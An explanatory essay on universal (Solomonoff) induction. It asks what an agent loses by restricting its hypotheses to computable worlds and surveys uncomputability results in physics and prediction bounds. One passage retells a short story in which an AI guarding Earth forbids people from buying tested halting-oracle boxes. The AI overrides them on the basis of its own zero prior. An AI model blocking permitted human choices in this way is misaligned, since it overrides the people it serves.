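# What an agent loses by restricting its hypotheses to finitely describable worlds

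## What does it mean to restrict an agent's hypotheses?

In the formal theory of reasoning, a learning agent is anything that receives observations and forms expectations about what it will observe next. Its hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds, or of rules generating observations, to which it gives some probability. Evidence shifts probability only among members of the class, so an agent whose class omits the real world can never come to believe in it.

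In 1964, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction whose hypothesis class includes every world that a computer program could generate. A lot of later work on ideal reasoners builds on his proposal, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. Although this class is very large, it leaves out almost all possible worlds in a precise mathematical sense, and people who work on the theory disagree about how much that matters.

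### Priors and Bayes' rule

Before it sees any evidence, the agent gives each hypothesis H a probability P(H), its prior. Each hypothesis also implies a probability P(E|H) for any piece of evidence E. When E arrives, the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the average of P(E|H) over the class of hypotheses, weighted by the priors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that Bayes' rule follows directly from the axioms of probability, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the rule. People can reasonably disagree about which class and prior to use.

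Suppose an agent is about to watch a long series of coin tosses. It gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. It gives zero to the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, which is true. After 20 heads in a row, P(E|H) × P(H) is about 0.00000086 for the fair coin, 0.00115 for the 80% coin, and 1 × 0 = 0 for the two-headed coin. Dividing each by their total gives the 80% coin a probability of 99.9%. Even after a billion heads, the agent still gives the two-headed coin probability zero and expects tails about one time in five.

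Another agent differs only in moving a prior probability of one in a million from the fair coin to the two-headed coin. After 20 heads, it gives the two-headed coin, the true hypothesis, a probability of only 0.09%. That probability rises to 87% after 60 heads and above 99.99% after 100.

We can measure the difference with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. With logarithms to base two, the loss is measured in bits. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit, a correct forecast made with certainty has no loss, and a forecast of zero for something that then happens has infinite loss. The agent with the zero prior eventually loses about 0.32 bits on every toss, so its total loss grows without limit, while the other agent's total stays below 20 bits however long the run of heads continues.

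### How many hypotheses can have a positive prior

An agent cannot solve this problem by giving every conceivable hypothesis at least a little probability. The probabilities of rival hypotheses sum to at most one, so at most ten of them can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can have 1/1000 or more, and so on. Every hypothesis with a positive prior turns up at some stage of this count, and each stage adds only finitely many, so all of them fit in a single list. Mathematicians call such a set countable. Every hypothesis in an infinite countable set can have positive probability, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on sums to one. But Georg Cantor showed in 1873 that no list contains all the real numbers, and the same holds for those between 0 and 1.

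A coin's bias can be any number in that range. Statisticians handle continuous quantities with a density, which assigns probability to intervals instead of points. Under a uniform density, the probability that the bias lies between a and b is b − a, so the interval from 0.70 to 0.71 gets 1% and each exact value gets zero. This zero is milder than the one in the coin example because every interval around the true bias has positive probability, and enough tosses will concentrate nearly all of the agent's confidence in as narrow an interval as one likes. The agent's forecasts come out right in the end, but it can never come to believe that the bias is exactly a particular number.

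Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this problem with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. An agent starts with a uniform density over the share of ravens that are black. After seeing 1,000 black ravens, it is about 99% confident that the next ten will be black too. Yet even after a million, it gives probability zero to the share being exactly 100%, which amounts to certainty that exceptions exist. One solution is to give that exact value a positive prior probability. If the prior probability that all ravens are black is one half, seeing 100 black ravens raises it to about 99%. Someone must then choose which other values, such as one half or 1/π, also get positive probability, and there can be only countably many. Rathmanner and Hutter favour including every computable number, which is any number that a program can calculate to whatever precision is required.

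### Programs, sequences and measures

In 1936, Alan Turing defined exactly what a program can compute by describing an imaginary machine. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each step. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can calculate anything a person could by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine from a coded description of it, much as an ordinary computer runs programs. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs.

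Some programs halt and others run for ever. The halting problem is to determine which a given program will do, and no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and runs for ever if it does or halts if it does not. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. A halting oracle is an imagined device that solves the halting problem for every program.

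An infinite sequence of zeros and ones is computable if some program, given any number n, outputs the nth digit and halts. The binary digits of π form such a sequence. Now suppose all programs are numbered, and consider the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. This sequence is not computable, because a program that computed it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

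Worlds can also involve chance, so the theory uses probability measures over sequences. In the usual definition (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*), a measure μ assigns to each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability one, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because the next digit after x must be 0 or 1. The measure is computable if a program can calculate μ(x) for every x to any required precision.

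This class excludes worlds whose probabilities no program can calculate, but it still includes worlds whose histories no program could have printed in advance. A fair coin, for example, gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to every string of n tosses, so the fair-coin measure is computable, but the sequence the coin actually produces is almost surely uncomputable. Any single infinite sequence has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n, so its probability is zero, and because there are only countably many computable sequences, their total probability is also zero. This does not harm an agent that has the fair-coin measure in its class. The agent forecasts one half for each toss, and nobody who knows only the past tosses can expect to do better.

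In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the stricter assumption that the entire history of our universe has a finite description. This description covers even what looks like noise, which a pseudorandom generator inside the universe's program might produce.

### The universal prior

An agent must still assign weights to the hypotheses in a countable class, and Solomonoff based his on description length. An object's description length, often called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine. A thousand nines in a row have a short description, because a short loop can print them. A typical random thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another universal machine changes every object's description length by at most the same fixed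 amount, the length of a program that translates between the machines. Sterkenburg warns that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because for any particular object one can choose two machines that give it description lengths differing by as much as one likes.

The universal prior weights every program by two to the power of minus its length, so a program of 10 bits outweighs a program of 20 bits by 1,024 to 1. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts it in terms of an experiment: give a universal machine fair coin flips for its program, and see how likely its output is to begin with the string x. That probability is

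M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

where "minimal" means that a program which has lost its last few bits no longer produces x. The condition prevents double counting and keeps the sum from exceeding one. The universal predictor conditions this prior on the past. Having seen x, it gives the next digit being 1 the probability M(x1)/M(x).

No program can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x. But we can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side, a few steps each in turn, and adding each program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total never falls and tends to M(x), but we can never tell how far it still has to rise. A function that a program can approach from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

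For technical reasons, theorists usually enlarge the class from the computable measures to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list all of the latter, but it cannot list all the computable measures without also including programs that fail to finish on some input. A semimeasure, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) defines it, is like a measure except that μ(x0) + μ(x1) may be less than μ(x). The shortfall accounts for programs that print x and then nothing more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds the universal prior from such a list, giving the semimeasure in position i a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the description length of i. This prior agrees with the coin-flip version to within a constant factor.

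Either way, the agent gives no weight to a world whose probabilities no program can even approximate from below. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that one could formally add all the non-computable worlds to the class without changing any prediction, since each would have a prior of zero.

### Computable, finitely describable, bounded in size

People often treat three different restrictions on an agent's hypotheses as one. The agent may consider only computable worlds, only worlds with a finite description in some language, or only worlds below a certain size.

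The limit on size is the narrowest. Any finite history is computable, however long and patternless, because a program can simply contain it and print it. (Chance complicates this slightly. A single coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number makes a very small world with an uncomputable law.)

A computable world can be infinite. One example is a cellular automaton made of an endless row of cells, each black or white, that starts from a finite pattern on a white background. At every tick, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. The row and its history are both endless, but a program can find the colour of any cell after t ticks from only the 2t + 1 starting cells centred on it. Schmidhuber has worlds of this type in mind in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* when he equates "possible"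 with "computable". In these worlds, time runs in discrete steps, and finitely many bits describe the state at each step. Even so, for certain rules, no program can decide in every case whether a given pattern will ever appear.

Finitely describable worlds form a still wider set, and how wide depends on the description language. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber calls an object formally describable if a finite program, which may run forever, writes it out while revising each digit only finitely many times. The list of which programs halt meets this standard. A program can start with a list of zeros, run every program side by side, and change the nth digit to 1 if the nth program halts, so each digit changes at most once. But there is no general method for telling whether a 0 is final, so the list is describable but not computable.

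Richer languages can describe more sequences. Wei Dai's essay *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, and the discussion beneath it, consider a prior over descriptions written in a second-order logical theory such as a version of set theory. A description of l symbols, in an alphabet of n, would add n^(−l) to the probability of whatever it describes. No description should be the beginning of another, so that the total stays finite. A description must pick out its object but need not provide a way to calculate it. Still, the descriptions in any such language are finite strings, so there are only countably many of them, and most infinite sequences have no description.

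| World | Within a size limit | Computable | Finitely describable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed history of a million bits, with the limit set above that | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An endless cellular automaton started from a finite pattern | No | Yes | Yes |
| The list of which programs halt | No | No | Yes |
| A typical infinite run of coin tosses, taken as a fixed history | No | No | No |

A world's size is also easy to confuse with its description length. A few lines of code generate the endless automaton, while a patternless history of only a million bits takes about a million bits to describe. The universal prior gives less weight to longer programs, regardless of how large a world they produce.

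### Why theorists restrict the class

Theorists restrict an agent's hypotheses partly because they have to. A prior that sums to one can give positive probability to only countably many worlds, and a density gives each exact hypothesis probability zero. Theorists also want a guarantee that the agent's forecasts will converge to the true chances, and the standard guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states this result for the universal prior, where it holds whenever the data come from a computable measure.

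These considerations support using some countable class, but not the computable worlds in particular. The worlds that set theory can describe are also countable, and the basic convergence theorem, as Sterkenburg states it, covers any countable class of measures whose members all have positive weight. Computability has a technical advantage because a program can at least approach the universal prior from below. Otherwise, the case for choosing the computable worlds rests mostly on a belief about nature.

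Rathmanner and Hutter write that "any physical system we know of is computable." They do not treat quantum randomness as an exception, because a Turing machine with access to a random source can reproduce it. Hutter was more guarded in 2003, writing only that the world relevant to humans seems mainly computable. Schmidhuber assumes finite describability and calls the corresponding assumption about probabilities a major inductive bias. Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate and considers a defence that does not depend on it. Whatever nature is like, the prediction methods that people can build are programs, so it might be enough for an agent to do about as well as the best program could. The mixture of all computable measures meets that standard under log loss, but no program can compute the mixture.

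## Could our own universe be uncomputable?

If our universe is computable, an agent that considers only computable worlds has the truth among its hypotheses. Nobody has proved that it is or isn't computable. Researchers have found uncomputable solutions to equations that physicists use. They have also found questions about physical systems that no program can answer in every case. None of these results yet describes an uncomputable quantity that someone could observe.

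### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis is about human calculation, and the physical Church–Turing thesis makes a similar claim about nature. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) states the physical thesis separately for each physical theory, so it can be true of one theory and false of another. It is true of a theory if the numbers that systems obeying that theory can compute are exactly the numbers that Turing machines can compute.

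*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions. The most modest holds that Turing machines can compute every function that any computing device computes. A bolder version holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, and the boldest that every aspect of every real system is computable. Nobody knows whether any of them is true, and none follows from the thesis about human calculation. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose views *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) discusses, points out that we can easily describe imaginary machines that compute more than any Turing machine can.

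Quantum mechanics alone does not refute the thesis. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), he found that classical Turing machines could not simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. But as Borsten and Kim note, quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can. Their likely advantage is speed, which does not affect what is computable.

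For a learning agent, a universe counts as computable if some program could calculate the probability of every possible series of observations. Pure chance does not make a universe uncomputable, since the fair-coin measure is computable.

### Undecidable questions about computable worlds

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no program answers all of them correctly. In 1990, Cristopher Moore designed a system in which a single particle bounces between flat and curved mirrors in a box. The particle's path reproduces the steps of a universal Turing machine, so asking whether it will ever reach a certain region can amount to asking whether a program halts. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) reports that virtually any question about the particle's long-term behaviour is undecidable.

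Yet someone watching the particle would see nothing uncomputable, because the undecidable question is about an endless future, which no observer sees in full. Given the particle's starting state, a program can calculate where it will be after any stated time. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold makes this point about such systems in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* and calls their kind of non-computability "routine".

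Schmidhuber describes a universe that is uncomputable in a more troublesome way. Its apparently random noise is really a list of which programs halt. People living there would receive this uncomputable data one bit at a time, and an agent with only computable hypotheses could never come to believe the rule behind it.

The best-known undecidability result in physics resembles Moore's box more than Schmidhuber's universe. It concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a quantum system's lowest energy and its next lowest. Materials can change phase when this gap vanishes. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no program can always determine whether an infinite grid of particles has a gap, even when given a complete description of the forces between neighbours.

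Perales-Eceiza and colleagues explain the underlying idea with a simpler system of square tiles with coloured edges, which may touch only where the colours match. One can design the tiles so that each row records the state of a Turing machine one step after the previous row. If one then fixes the first row and leaves out the tiles the machine needs to halt, the remaining tiles can cover the rest of the half-plane only if the machine runs for ever. In the physical version, each particle's state represents a tile, and every mismatch adds some energy. The lowest possible energy is zero on grids of every size if and only if the machine never halts. Cubitt and colleagues solved the harder problem of designing a quantum system with the same forces everywhere whose gap depends on whether a program halts.

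The result holds only for an infinite grid. For any finite number of particles, a program can calculate the energy levels. This doesn't seem to make the result meaningless, an objection Tachikawa (2022) mentions in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe materials whose properties would change abruptly once a sample passed some enormous size, and no program could calculate that size in every case. An experimenter who extrapolated from smaller samples would be badly wrong. But the behaviour of each finite sample is computable, so these materials give no reason to look beyond computable worlds.

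### Games that need infinite dimensions

Another result concerns entanglement, the quantum link between separated particles. In one kind of game, a referee asks two players one question each, and they must answer without communicating. Sharing entangled particles can help them win more often. Theorists describe the players' separation in two ways. In the tensor-product description, each player has a separate system with any finite number of dimensions. In the commuting-operator description, both act on one infinite-dimensional system, and the order in which they act makes no difference.

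In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that no program can always determine the players' best chance of winning with finite-dimensional systems, even when that chance is guaranteed to be either 100% or at most 50%. Mathematicians call the theorem MIP* = RE, after the two classes of problems it shows to be the same.

The two descriptions of separation must therefore sometimes give different best chances of winning. If they always agreed, a program could get a rising lower estimate by trying larger and larger finite-dimensional systems, and a falling upper estimate from a known series of calculations on the infinite-dimensional description. The estimates would converge, and the program could then tell which side of the guarantee was true, but Ji and colleagues had proved this impossible. So in at least one game, some infinite-dimensional strategies have a better chance of winning than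 finite-dimensional strategies can achieve or even approximate.

To observe this, experimenters would have to play such a game and win more often than the finite-dimensional limit allows. Noise could be a serious obstacle. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, under one type of noise, approximating the best chance of winning becomes computable. Winning that often would be strong evidence against every finite-dimensional model of the experiment. But explaining the result would not require an uncomputable hypothesis, because a game with finitely many questions and answers has a finite table of probabilities, which fractions can approximate to any desired precision.

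### A wave with an uncomputable future

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an uncomputable solution to a much more familiar equation, which describes waves such as sound spreading through three-dimensional space. At the start, the wave's height is a computable function of position. One unit of time later, the function is still continuous but no longer computable.

This can happen because waves focus. Ripples that start all over a sphere can reach its centre together, and the wave's height there depends on both the height and the steepness of the starting wave. Boche and Pohl (2022) note in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* that no program can calculate slopes in general, even for smooth curves.

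To see why, imagine a curve along a line divided into stretches, one for each program. If the kth program halts, the kth stretch has a bump with a slope of 1/k at a marked point, and the bump is smaller the longer the program took to halt. If the program never halts, the stretch is flat. A program can calculate the height of this curve to within a millionth by running the programs assigned to the stretches until any bump still missing must be lower than that. But calculating the slope at every marked point would solve the halting problem.

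Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, showed that the problem disappears if the data specify the starting wave's slope as precisely as its height, because a program can then calculate the later height. It also disappears in Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two waves includes average differences in slope as well as height. This is a natural way to measure error in physics because a wave's energy depends on its slope. Tiny, steep ripples can barely change a wave's height while adding a lot of energy.

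Could someone still use the original example to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine? Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considered three attempts:

- Prepare the exact starting wave. This would mean satisfying infinitely many conditions, and measurement can guarantee only finitely many.
- Prepare a series of waves whose heights get closer and closer to the right ones. The later waves need not settle down to anything, because small errors in height can hide large errors in slope.
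- Make the slopes get closer too. The later waves would then approach the uncomputable one, but no program can list the slopes that the experimenter has to produce.

Weihrauch concluded that such a machine seemed very unlikely, even under generous assumptions about measurement. His argument does not prove that every such experiment is impossible, and he acknowledged that it was unclear how much a proof would require.

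Two papers from 2026 give similar examples. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* shows that computable boundary values can lead to an uncomputable minimum energy in a standard problem about finding a smooth function from its values on a boundary. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* examines equations whose solutions depend on the slopes of their inputs. For any computable starting values, one computable input gives a computable solution and another gives an uncomputable one. An experimenter would again have to control the input with unlimited precision to exploit this.

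### Quantum gravity

A theory could also predict an uncomputable number without a specially prepared starting state. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, Geroch and Hartle (1986) call a number measurable if a technician with raw materials and a finite list of instructions could find it to within any chosen error. The materials must be unprepared, because otherwise someone could supply two rods whose lengths had an uncomputable ratio. Every computable number is measurable, because the technician could follow instructions to build a computer and run a program that calculates it. Geroch and Hartle argue that every measurable number specified by a familiar theory is also computable.

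They thought quantum gravity might be an exception. In one approach, physicists average over all possible four-dimensional geometries of the universe. They can approximate this average by joining a limited number of simple four-dimensional blocks in every possible way and counting each underlying shape once. But no program can decide in every case whether two assemblies have the same topological shape, which ignores stretching and bending.

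Geroch and Hartle left open whether quantum gravity is uncomputable. Another method might give the same average without identifying duplicates, and even a series of uncomputable approximations can approach a computable number. The correct theory might count the duplicates, or might not involve this sum. Geroch and Hartle were also unsure whether anyone could measure the average.

If an uncomputable theory turned out to be right, physicists could still test it. They might calculate a prediction to within 10%, then need a new idea to reach 1% and another to reach 0.1%. In an example Hartle later gave in *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, some level of accuracy might require only shapes made of fewer than 100 blocks, and physicists might find a way to tell all of those apart. Their method would probably fail for shapes made of up to 10,000 blocks. Geroch and Hartle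 considered this an inconvenience, "far from a disaster for physics".

### Endless computation in a finite time

General relativity seems to offer a more direct way to solve the halting problem. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for an infinite time by its own clock, while an observer can receive signals from the computer's whole path after waiting only a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If the observer has received no signal by the end of that finite wait, the program never halts.

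Examples include rotating black holes that last forever and anti-de Sitter space, a model universe with a negative cosmological constant. Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects ruin the scheme in both. In anti-de Sitter space, the computer's acceleration exposes it to heat radiation. Even at a low temperature, over an infinite time the computer will almost surely meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. A black hole evaporates unless something keeps feeding it. Surrounding it with radiation would prevent that, but the same radiation would eventually destroy the computer waiting outside.

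They also calculate how much an observer could speed up a computation. In flat spacetime, the observer can accelerate away and return to find that the computer has aged much more. Acceleration heats the observer too, which leads to the limit

ln α ≤ πTτ

where α is the computer's elapsed time divided by the observer's, τ is the observer's elapsed time, and T is the highest temperature that the observer can survive, all in units that set the basic physical constants to one. At room temperature, this would allow α to reach about e^(10¹⁴) after a single second. That is an absurdly generous limit, but solving the halting problem in this way requires an infinite speed-up.

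The argument against Malament–Hogarth computers is not conclusive. It uses rough estimates and unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, and Borsten and Kim exclude observers made purely of information, who could travel as signals at the speed of light. But the argument does shift the burden of proof, because relativity alone no longer provides a plausible design for a halting oracle.

### Does a finite region contain infinite information?

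Some physical arguments support computability more directly. Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of a given size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. In the same units, the number of states N satisfies ln N ≤ πED, where E is the energy and D is the diameter. For a kilogram of matter in a ball one metre across, the limit is about 10⁴³ bits.

A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself if nothing disturbs it, so a finite table describes its whole future. It is therefore hard to see how an isolated object could deterministically produce an endless uncomputable sequence. The argument is weaker for the universe as a whole, which might be infinite, and for a region that keeps receiving information from outside. A system involving chance could also have uncomputable probabilities in its rules, even if it had only two states.

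The physicist Nicolas Gisin makes a related argument against infinitely precise real numbers. In textbook mechanics, a particle's position is a real number with infinitely many digits. For almost all real numbers, those digits contain infinite information, and Gisin argues that a finite volume of space cannot hold it. In his view, the digits far past the decimal point have no values at first and acquire them by chance over time. Small differences grow quickly in chaotic systems, so these digits soon affect visible motion.

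If Gisin is right, a particle's starting position contains no uncomputable sequence. The new digits would behave more like coin tosses, whose probabilities are computable. But someone can reject his premise by holding that a quantity can have an exact value even when nobody could distinguish it from nearby values, and limits on distinguishable states do not settle that disagreement.

### What observation could establish

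No finite set of observations can prove that the world is uncomputable, because every finite history is computable. An experiment also can't show that a physical constant is uncomputable, since it yields only finitely many digits and some computable number matches them all. Geroch and Hartle add that, without a theory, experimenters could not even show that a series of finer and finer measurements converges to any number.

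Finite observations cannot prove that the world is computable either. Every finite record is also the beginning of uncountably many uncomputable sequences.

Evidence can still favour an uncomputable hypothesis if the agent gave it some prior probability. Suppose people in Schmidhuber's universe have somehow checked a million bits of noise against the halting problem and found no errors. A computable hypothesis can also match these bits. Its program stores how many of the first million programs halt, runs all of them until that many have halted, and marks the rest with zeros. Storing this number takes about 20 bits, which reduces the hypothesis's weight under the universal prior by a factor of about a million. To match a billion bits, the program must store a number of about 30 bits, which reduces the weight by another factor of about a thousand.

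The uncomputable hypothesis needs no such number, so its weight does not shrink as the record grows. The combined weight of the computable hypotheses that still fit the record tends to zero, so an agent that included the true rule would eventually become almost certain of it, though this could take a very long time. Checking the bits would also be difficult, because confirming a 0 requires proving that a program never halts, and no mechanical method can prove this for every such program.

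Nobody can prove that the world is uncomputable, but that does not justify giving the possibility a prior of zero. Nobody can prove that the world is computable either, so the same reasoning would give that possibility a prior of zero too. The success of computable theories is better evidence for a computable world, though physicists naturally look for theories they can calculate with and might have overlooked others. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

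Known physics gives good reason to expect our observations to be computable, at least to the accuracy anyone can measure, but it does not seem to justify certainty. A small positive prior for some uncomputable worlds is easier to defend than a prior of zero, although someone would have to choose which worlds receive it.

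## Does the restricted agent predict worse?

In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a short story by the computer engineer Wei Dai, an agent that considers only computable worlds seems to reason badly. Aliens tell the people of Earth that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell them black boxes that work as halting oracles, on condition that nobody opens them. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no errors. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It reasons with a version of the universal prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

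Dai argues that enough evidence could persuade people that the oracle is real. A 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, *A Potential Problem with Using Solomonoff Induction*, makes the same objection with a case from physics. Suppose physicists have a theory that explains everything except the value of one number, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They work out many of its binary digits, and someone notices that the nth digit is 1 exactly when the nth Turing machine halts. If the pattern held for every digit anyone could check, most people would come to take seriously the idea that it holds for all the digits, but an agent with the universal prior would always have to give that idea probability zero.

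Both objections are about what the agent can believe, but its forecasts are much better than the story suggests. For Dai's box, they are nearly as good as those of someone who knows the truth.

### Competing with every computable forecaster

Dai (2009) raised the problem again on a mailing list, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior is meant to compete with every computable way of assigning probabilities to what happens, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. A person who reasons about uncomputable physics is presumably still carrying out a computation, so some program in the universal prior performs the same computation and produces the same forecasts.

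A short proof supports this reply. Suppose a mixture gives each predictor i a positive weight w(i), and predictor i gives the whole string x a probability of μᵢ(x). The mixture's probability for x is

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

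−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log μᵢ(x) is the total log loss of predictor i, because the probability of a string is the product of the successive forecasts and logarithms turn products into sums. For example, a predictor that gives three digits in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 gives the three together a probability of 1/16, or 2⁻⁴, and its total loss is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits.

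So the mixture's loss exceeds predictor i's by at most −log w(i) bits, a number the agent sets before it sees any data. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds on every sequence x. The proof doesn't depend on where x came from, so x can be the output of a program, a coin or a halting oracle.

Suppose a predictor has a weight of 1/1024 in a mixture and loses 300 bits over the first thousand digits. The mixture then loses at most 310 bits. If the predictor has lost 300,000 bits after a million digits, the mixture has lost at most 300,010.

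In the universal prior, −log w(i) is roughly the length of the predictor's shortest description, so the guarantee can be weak in practice. If a scientist's way of reasoning took a trillion bits to describe, the mixture could fall a trillion bits behind the scientist before it caught up, which is more than most people could lose in a lifetime of predictions. The real gap may be much smaller, because simpler programs might capture most of what the scientist does, but this does not follow from the proof.

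Dai accepted Yudkowsky's point about prediction, agreeing that a computable human who came to believe in uncomputable physics would gain no lasting advantage over the universal predictor. But he went on to look for betting games in which such a person could win. The universal predictor is also limited by being uncomputable itself, and Hilary Putnam showed with a diagonal argument that no computable predictor could take its place.

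### A guarantee that does need a computable world

This result, called the regret bound, is easy to confuse with the convergence theorem, which applies only if one of the measures in the mixture, μ, generates the data. In that case, the mixture's forecasts converge to μ's with probability one.

The regret bound helps to explain why. When the digits really come from μ, μ's forecasts have the lowest expected log loss. A forecast that differs from μ's by 0.1, such as 0.6 instead of 0.5, adds at least 0.029 bits to the expected loss. If μ has a weight of 1/1024 in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss can never exceed μ's by more than 10 bits, so the expected number of its forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 350.

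This reasoning fails if the true measure is not in the mixture. The mixture will still forecast almost as well as any of its members, but if they all forecast badly, it may too. Sterkenburg compares this with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that no one can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

Sterkenburg points out that the mixture does not always converge on the right answers for a sequence, even when some predictor in it does. A predictor's losses can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, and a mixture whose total loss stays within 10 bits of that predictor's can still make a bad forecast from time to time. He also cites a proof that for any two universal predictors, built for example on different universal machines, there are sequences on which their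 forecasts never come to agree. In a computable world they would almost surely agree in the end, so this lasting disagreement is one disadvantage of meeting a world outside the class.

### A million answers from a halting oracle

Suppose the scientists in Dai's story number all programs and ask the box about them in order. At one question an hour, the first million answers take 114 years. Someone who gives each answer a probability of one half has a total log loss of a million bits over those answers.

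The universal predictor loses far less, because it can use the counting rule that matched the noise in Schmidhuber's universe. Suppose a program stores N and a guess k at how many of the first N programs halt. It runs those N programs until k have halted, then predicts that the box will output "never halts" for the rest.

If k is too small, the program stops waiting too soon and wrongly predicts that some slow program never halts. The box's answer for that slow program then rules out that value of k. If k is too large, the program waits forever and makes no forecasts. If k is right, the program gets all N answers right.

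Storing N and k takes about log N bits each. The universal prior therefore gives the correct record a weight of at least 2^(−2 log N − c), where c is the length of the fixed instructions, and the total loss is at most about 2 log N + c bits. The 2 log N term is about 40 bits for a million answers and 60 for a billion. The constant c depends on the universal machine and could easily be larger than either number, but it does not grow with N. If c were 1,000 bits, the average loss per answer would be at most about a thousandth of a bit over the first million answers and a millionth of a bit over the first billion.

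This agrees with a result that Janis Barzdins published in 1968. It applies to any infinite sequence of zeros and ones in which a program can eventually confirm every 1. If n is known, the first n digits can be described in at most log n bits plus a constant. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the result in the form used in Li and Vitányi's textbook.

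Someone who does not know n needs about log n more bits to learn it, which gives the total of 2 log n. Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* shows that this cannot be improved for some lists, because infinitely many of their initial segments need about 2 log n bits.

But that total is for a program that must print exactly n digits and stop. A forecaster has an easier task because it only has to be right about the first n digits and can do anything afterwards. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses this by counting the halting programs up to the next power of two, which is 2²⁰ for a million answers. The count takes about 20 bits, and the exponent takes a dozen or so more, so 40 bits is slightly more than enough.

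The loss must keep growing, though. The lecture notes also show that for some lists, a program that gets the first n entries right must be at least log n bits long. An agent that included the true rule among its hypotheses, with a prior of one in a million, would lose at most 20 bits however many answers it saw.

### Why no real computer could do this

Each rule that stores a count is computable, but no program can tell which count is right, and finding out can take longer than any time limit a program could calculate in advance. The universal predictor, a mixture of computable rules, can still predict the uncomputable sequence well because its definition places no limit on how long its programs run, so it conditions on what they would eventually print.

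The other half of Barzdins' lemma is that there is a list of the same kind for which, under any computable time limit, a program needs a number of bits proportional to n to produce the first n digits. The proportion depends on the time limit but is never zero.

The lemma also limits computable predictors, because any such predictor can be used to compress strings. It can encode a string in about as many bits as it loses on that string, and running it again recovers the string. If a computable predictor lost only 2 log n bits on the list, this encoding would give a short description that a program could decode within a computable time, which the lemma rules out. So every computable predictor loses an amount proportional to n on this list, while the universal predictor's loss grows only like log n.

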